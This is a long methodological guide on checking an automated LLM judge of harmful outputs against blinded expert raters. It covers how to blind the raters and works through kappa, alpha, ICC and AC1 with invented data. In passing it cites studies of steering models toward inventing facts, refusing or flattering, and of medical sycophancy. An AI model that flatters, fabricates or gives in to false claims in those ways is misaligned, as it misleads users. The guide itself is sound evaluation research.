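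Perhaps physicians judging advice in their own field rely on its content, while members of the public rely more on its source. If so, a team with good experts gains little by hiding the names. But it can't know this about its own experts in advance, and hiding a name takes almost no effort.

### What the judge's score does to the experts

The case for hiding the automated score is stronger. The closest experiment to a scoring study is *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025), in which 410 annotators made more than 7,000 annotations, some after seeing a label suggested by a language model. The suggestions didn't make the annotators faster, but they did make them more confident, and the annotators adopted so many that the overall distribution of labels changed. Language models also appeared to perform significantly better when the researchers evaluated them against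 the assisted labels.

Those annotators were crowdworkers on subjective tasks, but physicians are vulnerable too. In a trial in Lahore, Pakistan, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave 44 physicians six written cases and the option of consulting ChatGPT. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its answers. For half of them, the researchers had planted errors in three of ChatGPT's six suggestions. One flawed suggestion proposed the wrong nerve disease and cited a test result that the physicians had never received.

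*When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (Bihorac, 2026) reports that the physicians with flawed suggestions averaged 73.3% on a diagnostic reasoning score, compared with 84.9% for the others. These averages cover all six cases, so if the three accurate suggestions worked equally well in both groups, the flawed suggestions lowered scores on the other three by about 23 points. Consulting the AI was optional, and only about 70% of participants did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, whereas an expert rater shown a judge's grade next to every item cannot choose whether to see it.

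Bihorac also described a 2023 study by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues, in which 457 US clinicians assessed cases of acute respiratory failure. Systematically biased AI predictions lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and highlighting the parts of the X-ray that the model had used did little to help. A team that shows its experts the judge's written reasons, hoping they will spot the weak ones, will probably be disappointed too.

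Diagnosing a patient with optional advice is different from grading a text beside a number, so these effect sizes won't carry over. But even a moderate influence can distort the results a lot. In the invented pool, suppose that experts who see the judge's grade defer to it in 30% of the cases where they would otherwise have disagreed with it about whether a response was harmful.

| Invented data | Experts don't see the judge's grade | Experts see it |
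|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the judge, 48 items per severity level | 68.5% | 78.0% |
| Agreement with the judge, whole pool | 91.0% | 93.7% |
| Estimated harm rate in the pool | 4.7% | 6.9% |
| Harmful responses that the judge missed | 88 | 62 |

The judge hasn't changed, but it now looks better on every line. The estimated harm rate rises because the experts accept 216 of the judge's 720 false alarms at severity 1 but miss only 26 more harmful responses at severity 0. A judge that missed more harm and raised fewer false alarms would lower the estimate.

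Diagnostic researchers evaluate a new test, such as a rapid swab, by comparing it with a trusted reference, such as a laboratory culture. They have long had a rule that the people who interpret the reference should not know the new test's result, and QUADAS-2, a standard checklist for such studies, includes a question about whether they did. If they did, some of the agreement may exist because the new test's result influenced how they interpreted the reference. In the invented study, the judge is the new test and the experts are the reference, so the experts should not see the judge's results.

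Some teams will want to know how experts perform with the judge's help, for example because a company plans to use them together. They can collect and lock each expert's own score, then show the expert the judge's grade and ask for a second score. The locked score is the one to compare with the judge's grade, and the change between the expert's two scores measures the judge's influence.

### Preparing the items

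Each item needs a random code that reveals nothing about its model or stratum. A label such as "B3-017" reveals both to anyone who works out the pattern. Someone who isn't a rater should keep the key that links codes to models, strata and judge scores. In *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis*, Yao, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave each of 21 research plans a random identifier, removed model names, labels for the method of generation and other obvious cues, and stored the key where the reviewers couldn't reach it. Strict blinding was especially important because the researchers worked for the company whose product they were testing.

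The team then removes text that could identify the model. Outputs sometimes include the name of the model or its developer, and prompts can include the model's name too. A search finds most of these names, and the team can replace them with a neutral placeholder. It can also remove a model's consistent habits, such as a particular closing offer of further help, if they don't affect the score. The team should apply the same written rules to every model and keep the original text and a log of changes. Before scoring begins, a colleague who won't be a rater can try to identify the models behind 20 prepared items, which usually shows what the rules missed.

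Expert raters still need to see everything that affects the correct score. This includes the conversation before a response, which often determines whether the response is harmful.

Each expert should get the items in a different random order. At five minutes per item, 192 items take 16 hours, and experts may become stricter or more tired over that time. If all of model A's responses came first, that change would look like a difference between models. Random order spreads it across models and severity levels. Keeping answers to the same prompt apart is also sensible, unless the task is to compare them directly.

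The team also needs to hide the severity level from which it drew each item. An expert who receives a folder of 48 "level 3" responses has in effect seen the judge's grades. Presenting the items in random order prevents this, but the experts will still notice that many of them are harmful. In the invented sample, about 45% of items are harmful, compared with less than 5% of the pool. An expert who expects mostly safe responses may start to wonder whether they are rating too strictly. The team can tell all the experts beforehand that the sample contains unusually many serious cases and that an item's position gives no clue to its severity.

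The experts should score alone and discuss nothing until every score is locked. Otherwise a confident colleague can influence their scores just as a visible judge score would, and agreement between the experts is weak evidence of how well each of them can score. If another person settles disagreements, that adjudicator should also be blind to the model and the judge's score. An adjudicator who can see the judge's score will tend to settle hard cases in the judge's favor, and these are the cases in which the judge most needs testing. The team should not open the key until it has fixed the scores and the analysis plan.

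Blinding alone does not make the scores reliable. In Yao and colleagues' study, two blinded experts differed by an average of 0.67 points on a seven-point scale, more than the 0.39-point difference between the methods they were comparing.

### Two blinded studies

*What Does Activation Steering Control?* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) is a good example of the whole procedure on a small budget. Activation steering changes a model's behavior by adding a fixed signal to its internal activity while it writes. The researchers tested whether this made models invent facts, refuse requests or flatter users more often. Three language models scored 918 responses from 0 to 10, and people checked 180 of them. Those 180 covered ten questions for each of the three behaviors, answered by two models at three settings: steered away from the behavior, not steered, and steered toward it.

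The settings were the most important thing to hide, because a rater who knows that the researchers have pushed a model toward inventing facts will look harder for inventions. The two annotators did not see the setting, the model or the automated scores, and each worked through a separately shuffled list. They also marked the passage that supported each score, which is worth copying because it lets the team check the scores against the text later. The researchers used random identifiers to match the two sets of scores afterward.

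On 17 responses the annotators differed by at least three points, and an adjudicator with the same information hidden decided the final score. The final human scores correlated at 0.927 with the automated panel's, about as high as the 0.930 between the two annotators. The human raters had not seen the panel's scores, so this agreement is evidence about the panel. But the annotators were volunteers from a university community, so it isn't evidence about how experts would score. The adjudicator was also an author of the study and knew what it was testing, but this could have affected only the 17 adjudicated responses, fewer than one in ten.

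A 2026 study in *Nature Medicine* used blinding to compare general models (GPT-5.2, Gemini and Claude) with OpenEvidence and UpToDate's AI, two tools built for clinicians. One part of the study used 100 real questions from physicians. heise online's *Medicine* reported that twelve US physicians rated the answers blind and in random order, scoring them from 1 to 4 for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity. They made 1,800 evaluations, an average of 150 each. TechTarget also described this part as a randomized, blinded review.

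The general models did better than OpenEvidence and UpToDate, which are built for medicine. The oncologist Ido Wolf wrote in The Jerusalem Post's *A surprise in the AI world* that people would intuitively expect the medical tool to do better. If the twelve physicians shared that intuition, seeing the names would have raised their ratings of OpenEvidence and UpToDate, and the study might have found a smaller difference or none.

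*Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) reported that the result was still controversial. If the physicians could recognize the products, blinding doesn't answer the objection that they favored certain brands, and a tool that builds its answers around journal citations may be easy to recognize. The study's multiple-choice test is better evidence against that objection, because opinions about brands couldn't affect the scores. Gemini scored 97.4% and OpenEvidence 89.6%.

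### When raters recognize the model anyway

Raters can recognize a source from its style alone. *Human vs. artificial intelligence* compared ChatGPT's answers to medication questions with physicians' answers. The evaluators were formally blinded, but all three could reliably tell which answers were ChatGPT's. They may have known the style from using such tools, and may also have known of an earlier finding that chatbot answers are longer. The physicians' answers were rated higher, and the paper acknowledges that this may be partly because the evaluators recognized ChatGPT.

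Telling a person from a chatbot is probably easier than telling four chatbots apart, so blinding should work better in the invented study. But experts who use one of the models every day may well recognize it.

Study designers can make the responses look alike by stripping headings, bold type and lists, or by having another model rewrite everything in one style, but either method can remove part of what the experts are supposed to judge. Clear headings may be the reason a patient can follow a set of instructions. In the programming language Python, indentation is part of the syntax, so removing it can make working malicious code look harmless. Rewriting is worse, because it can drop a warning or correct an error, so the experts score text that the model being evaluated didn't write.

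How much formatting to remove depends on the rubric. When raters score the severity of harm, most bold type and headings can go, but code should stay as it is. If the rubric covers both content and presentation, one group of experts can score the content from plain text while another scores the presentation from the original. For a single overall score, it is usually better to keep the formatting and accept that some raters will recognize some models.

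The people who wrote the rubric are especially hard to blind. They have usually read many outputs while drafting it, so they may remember particular responses and which model wrote them. They also know what the researchers hope to find, and no preparation of the files can hide that. The evaluators in *Human vs. artificial intelligence* co-wrote the paper. The raters in Morabito and colleagues' check of GPT-5 belonged to the researchers' lab and knew the study's general aims, although they had seen none of its other data.

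Experts from outside the project are the better choice of raters. If the budget doesn't allow this, the authors can at least draft the rubric using outputs outside the sample and have an outsider score some of the same items for comparison. If raters will inevitably know the model, Morabito and colleagues suggest measuring their expectations with a short questionnaire so that the analysis can account for them.

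### Asking raters to guess

A team can test its blinding by asking the experts to guess which model wrote an item. It should wait until all scores are locked, because experts who have been asked are more likely to look for clues in later items. In the invented study, each expert could look again at 40 randomly chosen items, pick one of the four models for each, and give a confidence level and a reason. The reasons are often the most useful part because they can identify cues to remove from the next study, such as a model always ending with a question.

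With four models, an expert guessing at random will get about 10 of the 40 right, and 16 or more only about 3% of the time. A score of 11 rules out easy recognition, though it doesn't prove that blinding worked. A score of 25 means the expert could often identify the model, and the team should report this with the comparison.

Recognition alone doesn't show that the scores are biased. The natural check is to compare the scores of items that the expert attributed to different models, but the result is easy to misread. In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, licensed psychologists and psychotherapists rated psychological advice from AI and from human experts without knowing the source. They couldn't tell which was which (p = 0.27), and they rated the AI's advice higher for some kinds of empathy. Yet they gave far better ratings to advice they believed an expert had written, and about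 94% preferred the advice they attributed to an expert.

The raters' belief that an expert wrote the advice may have raised their ratings, or they may have thought the advice was good and concluded that an expert had written it. Their guesses fit both explanations equally well. Clinical trials have the same problem, because patients who improve tend to guess that they received the real drug. Partly for this reason, the 2010 version of CONSORT, the main reporting guideline for randomized trials, dropped its recommendation that researchers report how they tested their blinding.

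Comparing the responses an expert recognized as a particular model's with that model's other responses can give weak evidence of favoritism. More favorable scores for the recognized responses could reflect favoritism, or the responses most typical of a model may also be its best. The comparison is also imprecise. If an expert recognized 24 of a model's 48 responses, the difference in harm rates between the two halves would have a standard error of about 14 percentage points.

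Only randomly assigned labels can separate the two explanations. The team sets aside extra items, shows each to different experts under different model names, and compares the scores. Since the text is the same, any consistent difference comes from the name. The experts have to agree beforehand to a study that may include misleading information, and they need a full explanation afterward, as Morabito and colleagues gave their participants. The test also needs far more than the 24 ratings the invented study can spare, so it makes most sense for an organization that uses the same experts repeatedly.

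## How is agreement between raters measured?

After the experts score the items, the team can check how well the scores match. Agreement doesn't prove that the experts are right. If all three experts in the invented study overlooked the same harmful responses, they would agree perfectly about them.

The simplest measure is *percent agreement*, the share of items to which two raters gave the same score. Suppose two of the experts sort the 192 items into harmful and harmless:

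| Invented data | Expert 2: harmful | Expert 2: harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1: harmful | 74 | 12 | 86 |
| Expert 1: harmless | 10 | 96 | 106 |
| Total | 84 | 108 | 192 |

The two experts agree on 170 items, or 88.5%, but they would agree on many items even if they rated at random. Expert 1 calls 44.8% of items harmful and expert 2 calls 43.75% harmful. If each assigned verdicts at random at those rates, both would say "harmful" on about 19.6% of items (0.448 × 0.4375) and "harmless" on about 31.1% (0.552 × 0.5625). Chance agreement is therefore 50.7%.

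*Cohen's kappa*, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, compares the agreement above that level with the most that was possible:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

kappa = (0.885 − 0.507) / (1 − 0.507) = 0.77

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, and a negative value means less.

### Ordered grades and more than two raters

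Plain kappa treats all disagreements alike. If one expert grades a response 0 and another grades it 3, that counts no more than a 2 against a 3. *Weighted kappa* gives larger disagreements a larger penalty:

weighted kappa = 1 − (average observed penalty / average penalty expected by chance)

The penalty, which is unrelated to sampling weights, is usually either the number of levels between the two grades or the square of that number. In an invented example, two experts grade the severity of 100 responses from 0 to 3. Each expert uses every level 25 times, and they disagree on 20 responses. Plain kappa is 0.73 however far apart their grades are on those 20. With squared penalties, weighted kappa is 0.92 if every disagreement is by one level and 0.28 if every disagreement is between a 0 and a 3.

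Plain and weighted kappa can differ widely in real data too. Landis and Koch (1977), in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*, analyzed how two neurologists sorted 149 patients in Winnipeg into four grades, from certain multiple sclerosis to doubtful or none. The neurologists chose the same grade for only 64 patients, or 43%. Their table gives a plain kappa of 0.21 and a weighted kappa, with squared penalties, of 0.52. A team should choose the penalties before scoring starts and name them in its report, because otherwise it can pick whichever kappa looks better.

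*Fleiss' kappa* handles three or more raters. Observed agreement is the share of rater pairs that agree on each item, averaged over all items. Chance agreement is estimated from how often the raters as a group used each category. If two of three experts call a response harmful, one of the three pairs agrees. Suppose the three experts in the invented study are unanimous on 160 items and split on 32, and 45% of all their verdicts are "harmful". Observed agreement is (160 + 32/3) / 192, or 0.889. Chance agreement is 0.45² + 0.55², or 0.505, so Fleiss' kappa is 0.78.

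Fleiss' kappa ignores the order of grades, and its original form needs the same number of ratings for every item. In *Large-Sample Variance of Fleiss Generalized Kappa*, the statistician Kilem Gwet argued that researchers systematically misuse kappa's usual variance formula, which SPSS and other software adopted, and that the formula cannot produce valid confidence intervals.

*Krippendorff's alpha* is more flexible:

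alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

The observed part of alpha compares ratings of the same item, and the expected part compares ratings from anywhere in the study. The team chooses how to measure the distance between two ratings, so alpha works for categories, ordered grades and numbers. It also accepts any number of raters and uses every item with at least two ratings, so it is a good choice when an expert drops out halfway through.

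### Numerical scores and the harsh rater

For numerical scores, the usual measure is the *intraclass correlation coefficient* (ICC), the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between items:

ICC = item variance / (item variance + rater variance + error variance)

Rater variance comes from some raters being stricter overall than others. Error variance is everything else, such as an expert misreading one response.

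This formula is the *absolute agreement* form of the ICC, which asks whether raters give the same scores. The *consistency* form leaves rater variance out of the denominator, so it ignores differences in overall strictness. Three items are enough to show the difference:

| Invented data | Expert 1 | Expert 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Item 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Item 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Item 3 | 2 | 3 |

Expert 2 is always one point harsher. The items' average scores are 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, with a variance of 1. The experts' averages are 1 and 2, with a variance of 0.5, and there is no other error. (These are sample variances, which divide by one less than the number of values.) The results are:

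consistency = 1 / (1 + 0) = 1.00

absolute agreement = 1 / (1 + 0.5 + 0) = 0.67

Percent agreement is zero, because the experts never gave an item the same score.

An ordinary correlation between the two experts is also 1. It compares how far each score lies from that rater's own average, which removes any constant difference between the raters. For example, the correlations of 0.927 and 0.930 that Gao and colleagues found in their steering study would have been the same if the automated panel had scored every response one point higher.

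Correlation also does not detect differences in scale. If one expert gives three items 1, 2 and 3 on a ten-point scale and another gives them 2, 4 and 6, the correlation is again 1, but the consistency ICC is 0.80 and the absolute agreement ICC is 0.46.

Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues (2025), in *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?*, used both forms to compare four language-model judges with three human experts who had psychiatric training. The judges systematically gave higher scores than the experts. As the 2, 4 and 6 example shows, the consistency ICC ignores only a constant difference, so the paper overstates what consistency ignores when it describes it as rank agreement "regardless of scale".

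The choice between consistency and absolute agreement depends on what the team will do with the scores. Consistency is usually enough for ranking models if every expert scores every item. Estimating a failure rate requires absolute agreement, because a uniformly harsh expert would raise the rate. *Improving the reliability of measurements in orthopaedics and sports medicine* (Królikowska, Reichert and colleagues, 2023) makes a similar argument for clinical work, where a patient should get the same score from every examiner. Both values are easy to calculate, and *Intraclass correlation* (Liljequist, Elfving and Roaldsen, 2019) points out that a consistency value above the absolute agreement value is a sign of systematic differences between raters.

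The team also has to choose between the ICC for a single rater and the ICC for the mean of several raters. The ICC for the mean is normally higher because averaging cancels out part of the raters' errors, but it is correct only if the study uses the averaged scores. If three experts all score 50 items as a check and then divide the other items among themselves, most of the results come from one rater's scores, so the single-rater ICC is appropriate.

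Koo and Li (2016), in *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research*, identify ten forms of the ICC and ask researchers to state which one they used. Researchers should also say what they treated as an item. Badawi and colleagues, for example, averaged each judge's scores for each of nine response sources over 1,000 conversations, then calculated the ICC from those averages. A high value means the judge and the experts agreed about which sources were better overall, but they could still have disagreed about many individual responses.

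### Why high agreement can go with low kappa

*MHSafeEval* (Lee, Achananuparp et al., 2026) tested whether AI counselors harm simulated clients during a conversation, using GPT-4o-mini to judge the severity of the harm. To check the model's judgments, two experts independently labeled 100 dialogues as harmful or not, without seeing its verdicts. The model agreed with one expert on 86.8% of items and with the other on 80.0%. When an item counted as harmful only if both experts labeled it harmful, agreement was 77.9%. Kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, was only between 0.327 and 0.387.

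The published percentages imply these counts for the first expert, whom Lee and colleagues call annotator A:

| *MHSafeEval* | Annotator A: harmful | Annotator A: not harmful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: harmful | 75 | 5 | 80 |
| Judge: not harmful | 7 | 4 | 11 |
| Total | 82 | 9 | 91 |

The judge and annotator A each called about nine in ten dialogues harmful. Two raters assigning labels at random at those rates would agree 80.4% of the time, which leaves 19.6 points for agreement above chance. The judge and annotator A agreed 6.4 points more often than chance, so kappa is 6.4/19.6, or 0.33.

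This drop in kappa when one category dominates is called the *kappa paradox*, and it is less puzzling when agreement is measured separately for each category. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* (Shankar and Bangdiwala, 2014) describes an earlier proposal by Domenic Cicchetti and Alvan Feinstein to report *positive agreement* and *negative agreement*. Each is twice the number of items that both raters put in the category, divided by the total number of times the two raters used it. For annotator A, positive agreement is 150/162, or 93%, and negative agreement is 8/20, or 40%, so the judge and the expert agreed well about harmful dialogues but poorly about safe ones.

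Annotator B called fewer dialogues harmful, which changes the picture:

| Judge compared with | Percent agreement | Kappa | Positive agreement | Negative agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator A | 86.8% | 0.33 | 93% | 40% |
| Annotator B | 80.0% | 0.39 | 88% | 50% |

Percent agreement is higher for A, but kappa is higher for B. The last two columns show why, and they are more useful than either statistic for deciding whether to trust the judge. In this sample, the judge's "safe" labels are much weaker evidence than its "harmful" labels.

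Chance agreement also matters when researchers don't calculate kappa. Lee and colleagues had a second judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, regrade the AI counselors' replies. It agreed with the first judge, GPT-4o-mini, on 41% to 62% of them, depending on which model played the counselor. The researchers tested these figures against a chance level of 50%, which is right only if at least one judge calls exactly half the replies harmful. If both judges called 80% harmful, they would agree 68% of the time by chance, so even 62% agreement would be worse than chance.

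Feinstein and Cicchetti also described how kappa can be higher when two raters use the categories at different rates. Suppose two raters agree on 60 of 100 items (invented data). If one calls 60 items harmful and the other 70, kappa is 0.13. If the second rater instead calls only 30 harmful and they still agree on 60 items, kappa is 0.26. The raters differ more in strictness in the second case, but kappa is higher because they would agree less often by chance. A team should therefore report how often each rater used each category.

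### Gwet's AC1

One proposed remedy for the kappa paradox is *AC1*, which has the same structure as kappa but estimates chance agreement differently. Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, argued that raters agree by chance only when at least one of them is guessing, and that they guess on only some items. Kappa's calculation in effect treats every verdict as if it could have been random. For two categories, AC1 uses:

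chance agreement = 2p(1 − p)

Here p is the average share of items that the two raters put in one of the categories. The estimate of chance agreement is never above 0.5, and it shrinks as one category becomes dominant. For annotator A in *MHSafeEval*, p is 0.89, chance agreement is 0.196, and AC1 is 0.84. For annotator B, AC1 is 0.71.

In Gwet's own example, two raters classified 125 people as having a trait or not. They both said yes for 118 and disagreed about the other seven. They agreed 94.4% of the time and AC1 is 0.94, but Cohen's kappa is −0.02. It seems odd to say that raters who almost always agree are no better than chance. High agreement can also go with a high kappa when both categories are common. *Measurement in Health and Disease* has data on 94 schoolchildren who were asked twice whether they had ever smoked. Their answers matched 91.5% of the time, less often than those of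 Gwet's raters, but kappa is 0.80.

But Gwet's two raters never agreed that a person lacked the trait. Their data therefore contain no evidence that they can recognize such a person, and kappa's value near zero reflects this.

Vach and Gerke (2023) make the objection more generally in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*. If two raters each say yes to 90% of items and never say no to the same item, they agree on 80% of items, the lowest agreement possible at those rates. Kappa is then −0.11, but AC1 is 0.76. AC1 can also be high when the raters' verdicts are unrelated. If two experts each flagged a random 5% of responses without reading them, their expected AC1 would be about 0.90.

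Studies comparing the coefficients haven't settled which one to use. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* (Wongpakaran, Wongpakaran and colleagues, 2013) tested both on diagnoses of personality disorders in 67 patients and favored AC1, but Gwet was a co-author. Shankar and Bangdiwala found that AC1 handled unbalanced categories better than kappa, but recommended the B-statistic, which Bangdiwala had devised.

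Vach and Gerke's objection to AC1 seems decisive for studies of harmful outputs, because these studies are usually about the rare category, and AC1 can be high even if the raters never agree on a single case in that category. A team that wants to use AC1 can report it alongside kappa, positive agreement and negative agreement.

### Which coefficient to use

| Coefficient | Suitable scores | Number of raters | Missing ratings |
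|---|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | Categories or grades | Two, or an average over pairs | Uses items that both raters scored |
| Cohen's kappa | Unordered categories | Two | Uses items that both raters scored |
| Weighted kappa | Ordered grades | Two | Uses items that both raters scored |
| Fleiss' kappa | Unordered categories | Two or more | Original form needs equal numbers of ratings |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Categories, ordered grades or numbers | Two or more | Uses items with at least two ratings |
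| AC1 | Unordered categories (AC2 for ordered grades) | Two or more | Extended versions allow them |
| ICC | Numerical scores | Two or more | Needs a suitable statistical model |

The standard ICC formulas assume that every rater scored every item. *How to estimate intraclass correlation coefficients for interrater reliability* (ten Hove, Jorgensen and van der Ark, 2025) describes methods that can be used when raters are deliberately given different subsets of items.

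In the invented study, three experts grade the severity of the same items from 0 to 3. Krippendorff's alpha for ordered grades would suit these scores, and the team could add a two-by-two table of harmful and harmless verdicts for each pair of experts. The team doesn't need to calculate every measure in the table above, because reporting several coefficients for the same scores mostly lets readers pick the one they like.

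### What "substantial" agreement means

Many papers translate kappa into words that come from Landis and Koch:

| Label | Range of kappa |
|---|---|
| Almost perfect | Above 0.8 |
| Substantial | Above 0.6, up to 0.8 |
| Moderate | Above 0.4, up to 0.6 |
| Fair | Above 0.2, up to 0.4 |
| Slight | From 0 to 0.2 |
| Poor | Negative |

Landis and Koch introduced the labels so that they could discuss the two neurologists' diagnoses in consistent terms. They called the divisions "clearly arbitrary" and offered no evidence that a kappa of 0.61 is good enough for any particular purpose. The label can also change with how kappa is calculated. In their own example, agreement on the Winnipeg diagnoses had a plain kappa of 0.208, on the border between "slight" and "fair", but it is "moderate" when kappa is calculated with squared penalties.

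The labels also don't reflect the consequences of a disagreement. The first two experts in the invented study had a kappa of 0.77, which counts as "substantial", but they disagreed about 22 of the 96 responses that at least one of them called harmful. That may be acceptable in a comparison of models, where errors partly average out. It would be worrying if a single expert's verdict decided whether a response was safe to publish. *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa*, a statistics text on the University of York's website, says that what counts as good agreement depends on how people will use the assessment.

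Applying the labels to AC1 is even worse, as Vach and Gerke warn, because AC1 is usually higher than kappa for the same data. Annotator A's agreement with the judge would go from "fair" under kappa to "almost perfect" under AC1 for the same verdicts. A label from one study also may not apply to another with a different mix of items.

A better report starts with the raw table of verdicts, from which readers can calculate any coefficient they prefer. It should also explain how unclear verdicts were handled. Lee and colleagues excluded items that an expert rated neutral, nine for annotator A and ten for annotator B. These were probably among the harder cases. If they had all counted as disagreements, agreement with the judge would have been 79% and 72% instead of 86.8% and 80.0%.

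The coefficient also needs a confidence interval. With the usual large-sample formula, the 95% interval for annotator A's kappa runs from about 0.03 to 0.62, or from "slight" to "substantial" agreement. Annotator B's runs from about 0.16 to 0.61. The study therefore can't show which expert the judge matches better, and the true level of agreement remains very uncertain.

A team that checks an automated judge should also report how well the experts agree with each other. A kappa of 0.33 between a judge and an expert could mean that the judge is poor or that the task is hard for anyone. Lee and colleagues' table compares the judge only with the experts, but the published percentages put limits on how well the experts agreed with each other. Both experts gave clear verdicts on 86 dialogues, and they agreed that 62 were harmful. Each of the other 24 received at least one "not harmful" verdict.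 The experts gave at most 32 such verdicts in total, so they agreed on "not harmful" for at most eight dialogues.

Annotators A and B therefore agreed between 72% and 81% of the time, with a kappa of at most 0.41. The judge agreed with annotator A more often than annotator B did, and it agreed with annotator B about 81% of the time, the most that annotator A could have. So the judge's low kappa is only weak evidence that it judges these dialogues worse than an expert would.

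## How does oversampling severe cases change the agreement figures?

Kappa, correlation and the ICC depend on the mix of items as well as the raters, so figures from a sample balanced by severity don't hold for the pool. In the invented study, responses the judge rated severity 3 make up 1% of the pool but a quarter of the 192 items the experts score. Obviously severe and obviously harmless responses are easy to tell apart, so a sample with plenty of both usually makes the experts and the judge look more reliable than they are across the pool.

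Kappa can fall sharply when one category dominates (the kappa paradox), but some researchers choose it because they expect it to handle such imbalance well. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) tested language-model judges on responses to users showing signs of psychosis. Its stated reason for preferring kappa to the F1 score, another name for positive agreement, is that kappa "handles class imbalance in a robust manner".

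### The judge on the balanced sample and on the pool

Suppose the team counts the judge's severity levels 2 and 3 as flagged and levels 0 and 1 as passed. As before, the experts find harm in 1%, 10%, 70% and 95% of responses at levels 0 to 3. If they find harm at exactly those rates in the sample, the results are:

| Invented data | Balanced sample of 192 | Pool of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Judge flags, experts find harm | 41.25% | 3.05% |
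| Judge flags, experts find no harm | 8.75% | 0.95% |
| Judge passes, experts find harm | 2.75% | 1.68% |
| Judge passes, experts find no harm | 47.25% | 94.32% |
| Percent agreement | 88.5% | 97.4% |
| Kappa | 0.77 | 0.69 |
| Share of harmful responses that the judge flags | 94% | 64% |

The judge flags half of the balanced sample, so chance agreement there is 50%. In the pool it flags 4% and the experts find harm in 4.73%, so chance agreement is 0.04 × 0.0473 + 0.96 × 0.9527, or 91.65%. The two kappas are:

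balanced sample: (0.885 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.77

pool: (0.9737 − 0.9165) / (1 − 0.9165) = 0.69

The drop from 94% to 64% matters more than the drop in kappa. The judge passes 168 of the pool's 473 harmful responses, and 88 of those 168 are at severity 0. The pool has 8,800 responses at severity 0, but the balanced sample includes only 48 of them, and on average fewer than one of the 48 is harmful. A team that reported 94% would lead readers to think the judge misses about one harmful response in 16, when it misses more than one in three.

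Kappa falls much further if the judge makes more mistakes among the responses it passes. Suppose the experts overturn 10% of the judge's flags and 10% of its passes. Percent agreement is then 90% in both the balanced sample and the pool, but kappa is 0.80 in the sample and 0.38 in the pool. In the pool, 960 of the 9,600 passed responses are harmful, so the judge flags only 360 of the 1,320 harmful responses, or 27%.

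Oversampling can also make a judge look worse. If the experts scored equal numbers of responses from levels 1 and 2 only, where the judge's verdicts are least certain, kappa would be 0.60, compared with 0.69 for the whole pool. A sample of borderline cases, like the partial-credit answers that Wind and colleagues preferred in their tax-law study, may therefore understate agreement.

The effect of oversampling on a published agreement figure depends on how unbalanced the pool is. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026) studied medical sycophancy, in which a model gives in to a user's false claim. It checked its automated judge on 480 items with equal numbers of each verdict, and found a kappa of 0.866 against labels that two people had agreed on. With chance agreement at 50%, this means the judge matched those labels on about 93% of items. If both of the judge's verdicts were equally accurate and it called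 30% of a pool sycophantic, kappa would be 0.84, practically the same. If it called 10% sycophantic, kappa would be 0.70.

### The ICC and correlation

The ICC changes for a simpler reason: a balanced sample spreads the items out, which increases the variance between them.

For a rough calculation, suppose each response's true severity equals the judge's grade and the experts' errors have a variance of 0.30 (a typical error of just over half a grade). In the pool, the mean severity is 0.17 and the mean squared severity is 0.29, so the item variance is 0.29 − 0.17², or 0.26. In a sample with a quarter of the items at each severity level, the item variance is 1.25.

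| Invented data | Item variance | Error variance | ICC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pool | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| Balanced sample | 1.25 | 0.30 | 0.81 |

The experts are equally accurate in both rows. An ordinary correlation between two such experts would also be 0.47 in the pool and 0.81 in the balanced sample if their errors were independent.

Real experts probably make smaller errors on obviously harmless responses, which narrows the gap. If the error variance were 0.05 at severity 0 and 0.30 at the other levels, the ICC would be 0.77 in the pool and 0.84 in the balanced sample. A team can't tell from the balanced ICC alone how its experts' errors vary with severity, so it should also report the size of those errors at each level, in grades. A statement such as "two experts typically differ by half a grade at severity 2" is also easier to understand than an ICC.

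### Weighting the agreement table

The remedy for kappa is to weight the table before calculating anything from it. Each item counts as many times as its sampling weight, so an item from severity 0 counts 183 times and one from severity 3 about twice. (This is not the same as weighted kappa, whose weights are penalties for disagreement, but a study can use both.)

Take the sample from earlier in which the experts found 1, 5, 34 and 46 harmful items among the 48 at each level:

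| Invented data | Items in the sample | Estimated responses in the pool |
|---|---|---|
| Judge flags, experts find harm | 80 | 308 |
| Judge flags, experts find no harm | 16 | 92 |
| Judge passes, experts find harm | 6 | 267 |
| Judge passes, experts find no harm | 90 | 9,333 |

The usual formula applied to the last column gives a kappa of 0.61, and the estimated share of harmful responses that the judge flags is 308 out of 575, or 54%. The true values are 0.69 and 64%. Weighting has removed the distortion from the sampling, but it has left a lot of random error, because the result depends heavily on what the experts find at severity 0:

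| Harmful items among 48 at severity 0 (invented data) | Chance of this result | Estimated kappa in the pool | Estimated share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62% | 0.77 | 79% |
| 1 | 30% | 0.61 | 54% |
| 2 | 7% | 0.51 | 41% |

The other three levels stay as above. With 48 items per level, the standard error of the pool's kappa is about 0.12, based on a large-sample approximation that is rough for a sample this small. Sampling each level in proportion to the square root of its size lowers the standard error to about 0.09. Before drawing the sample, a team should decide whether it wants to report agreement for the pool.

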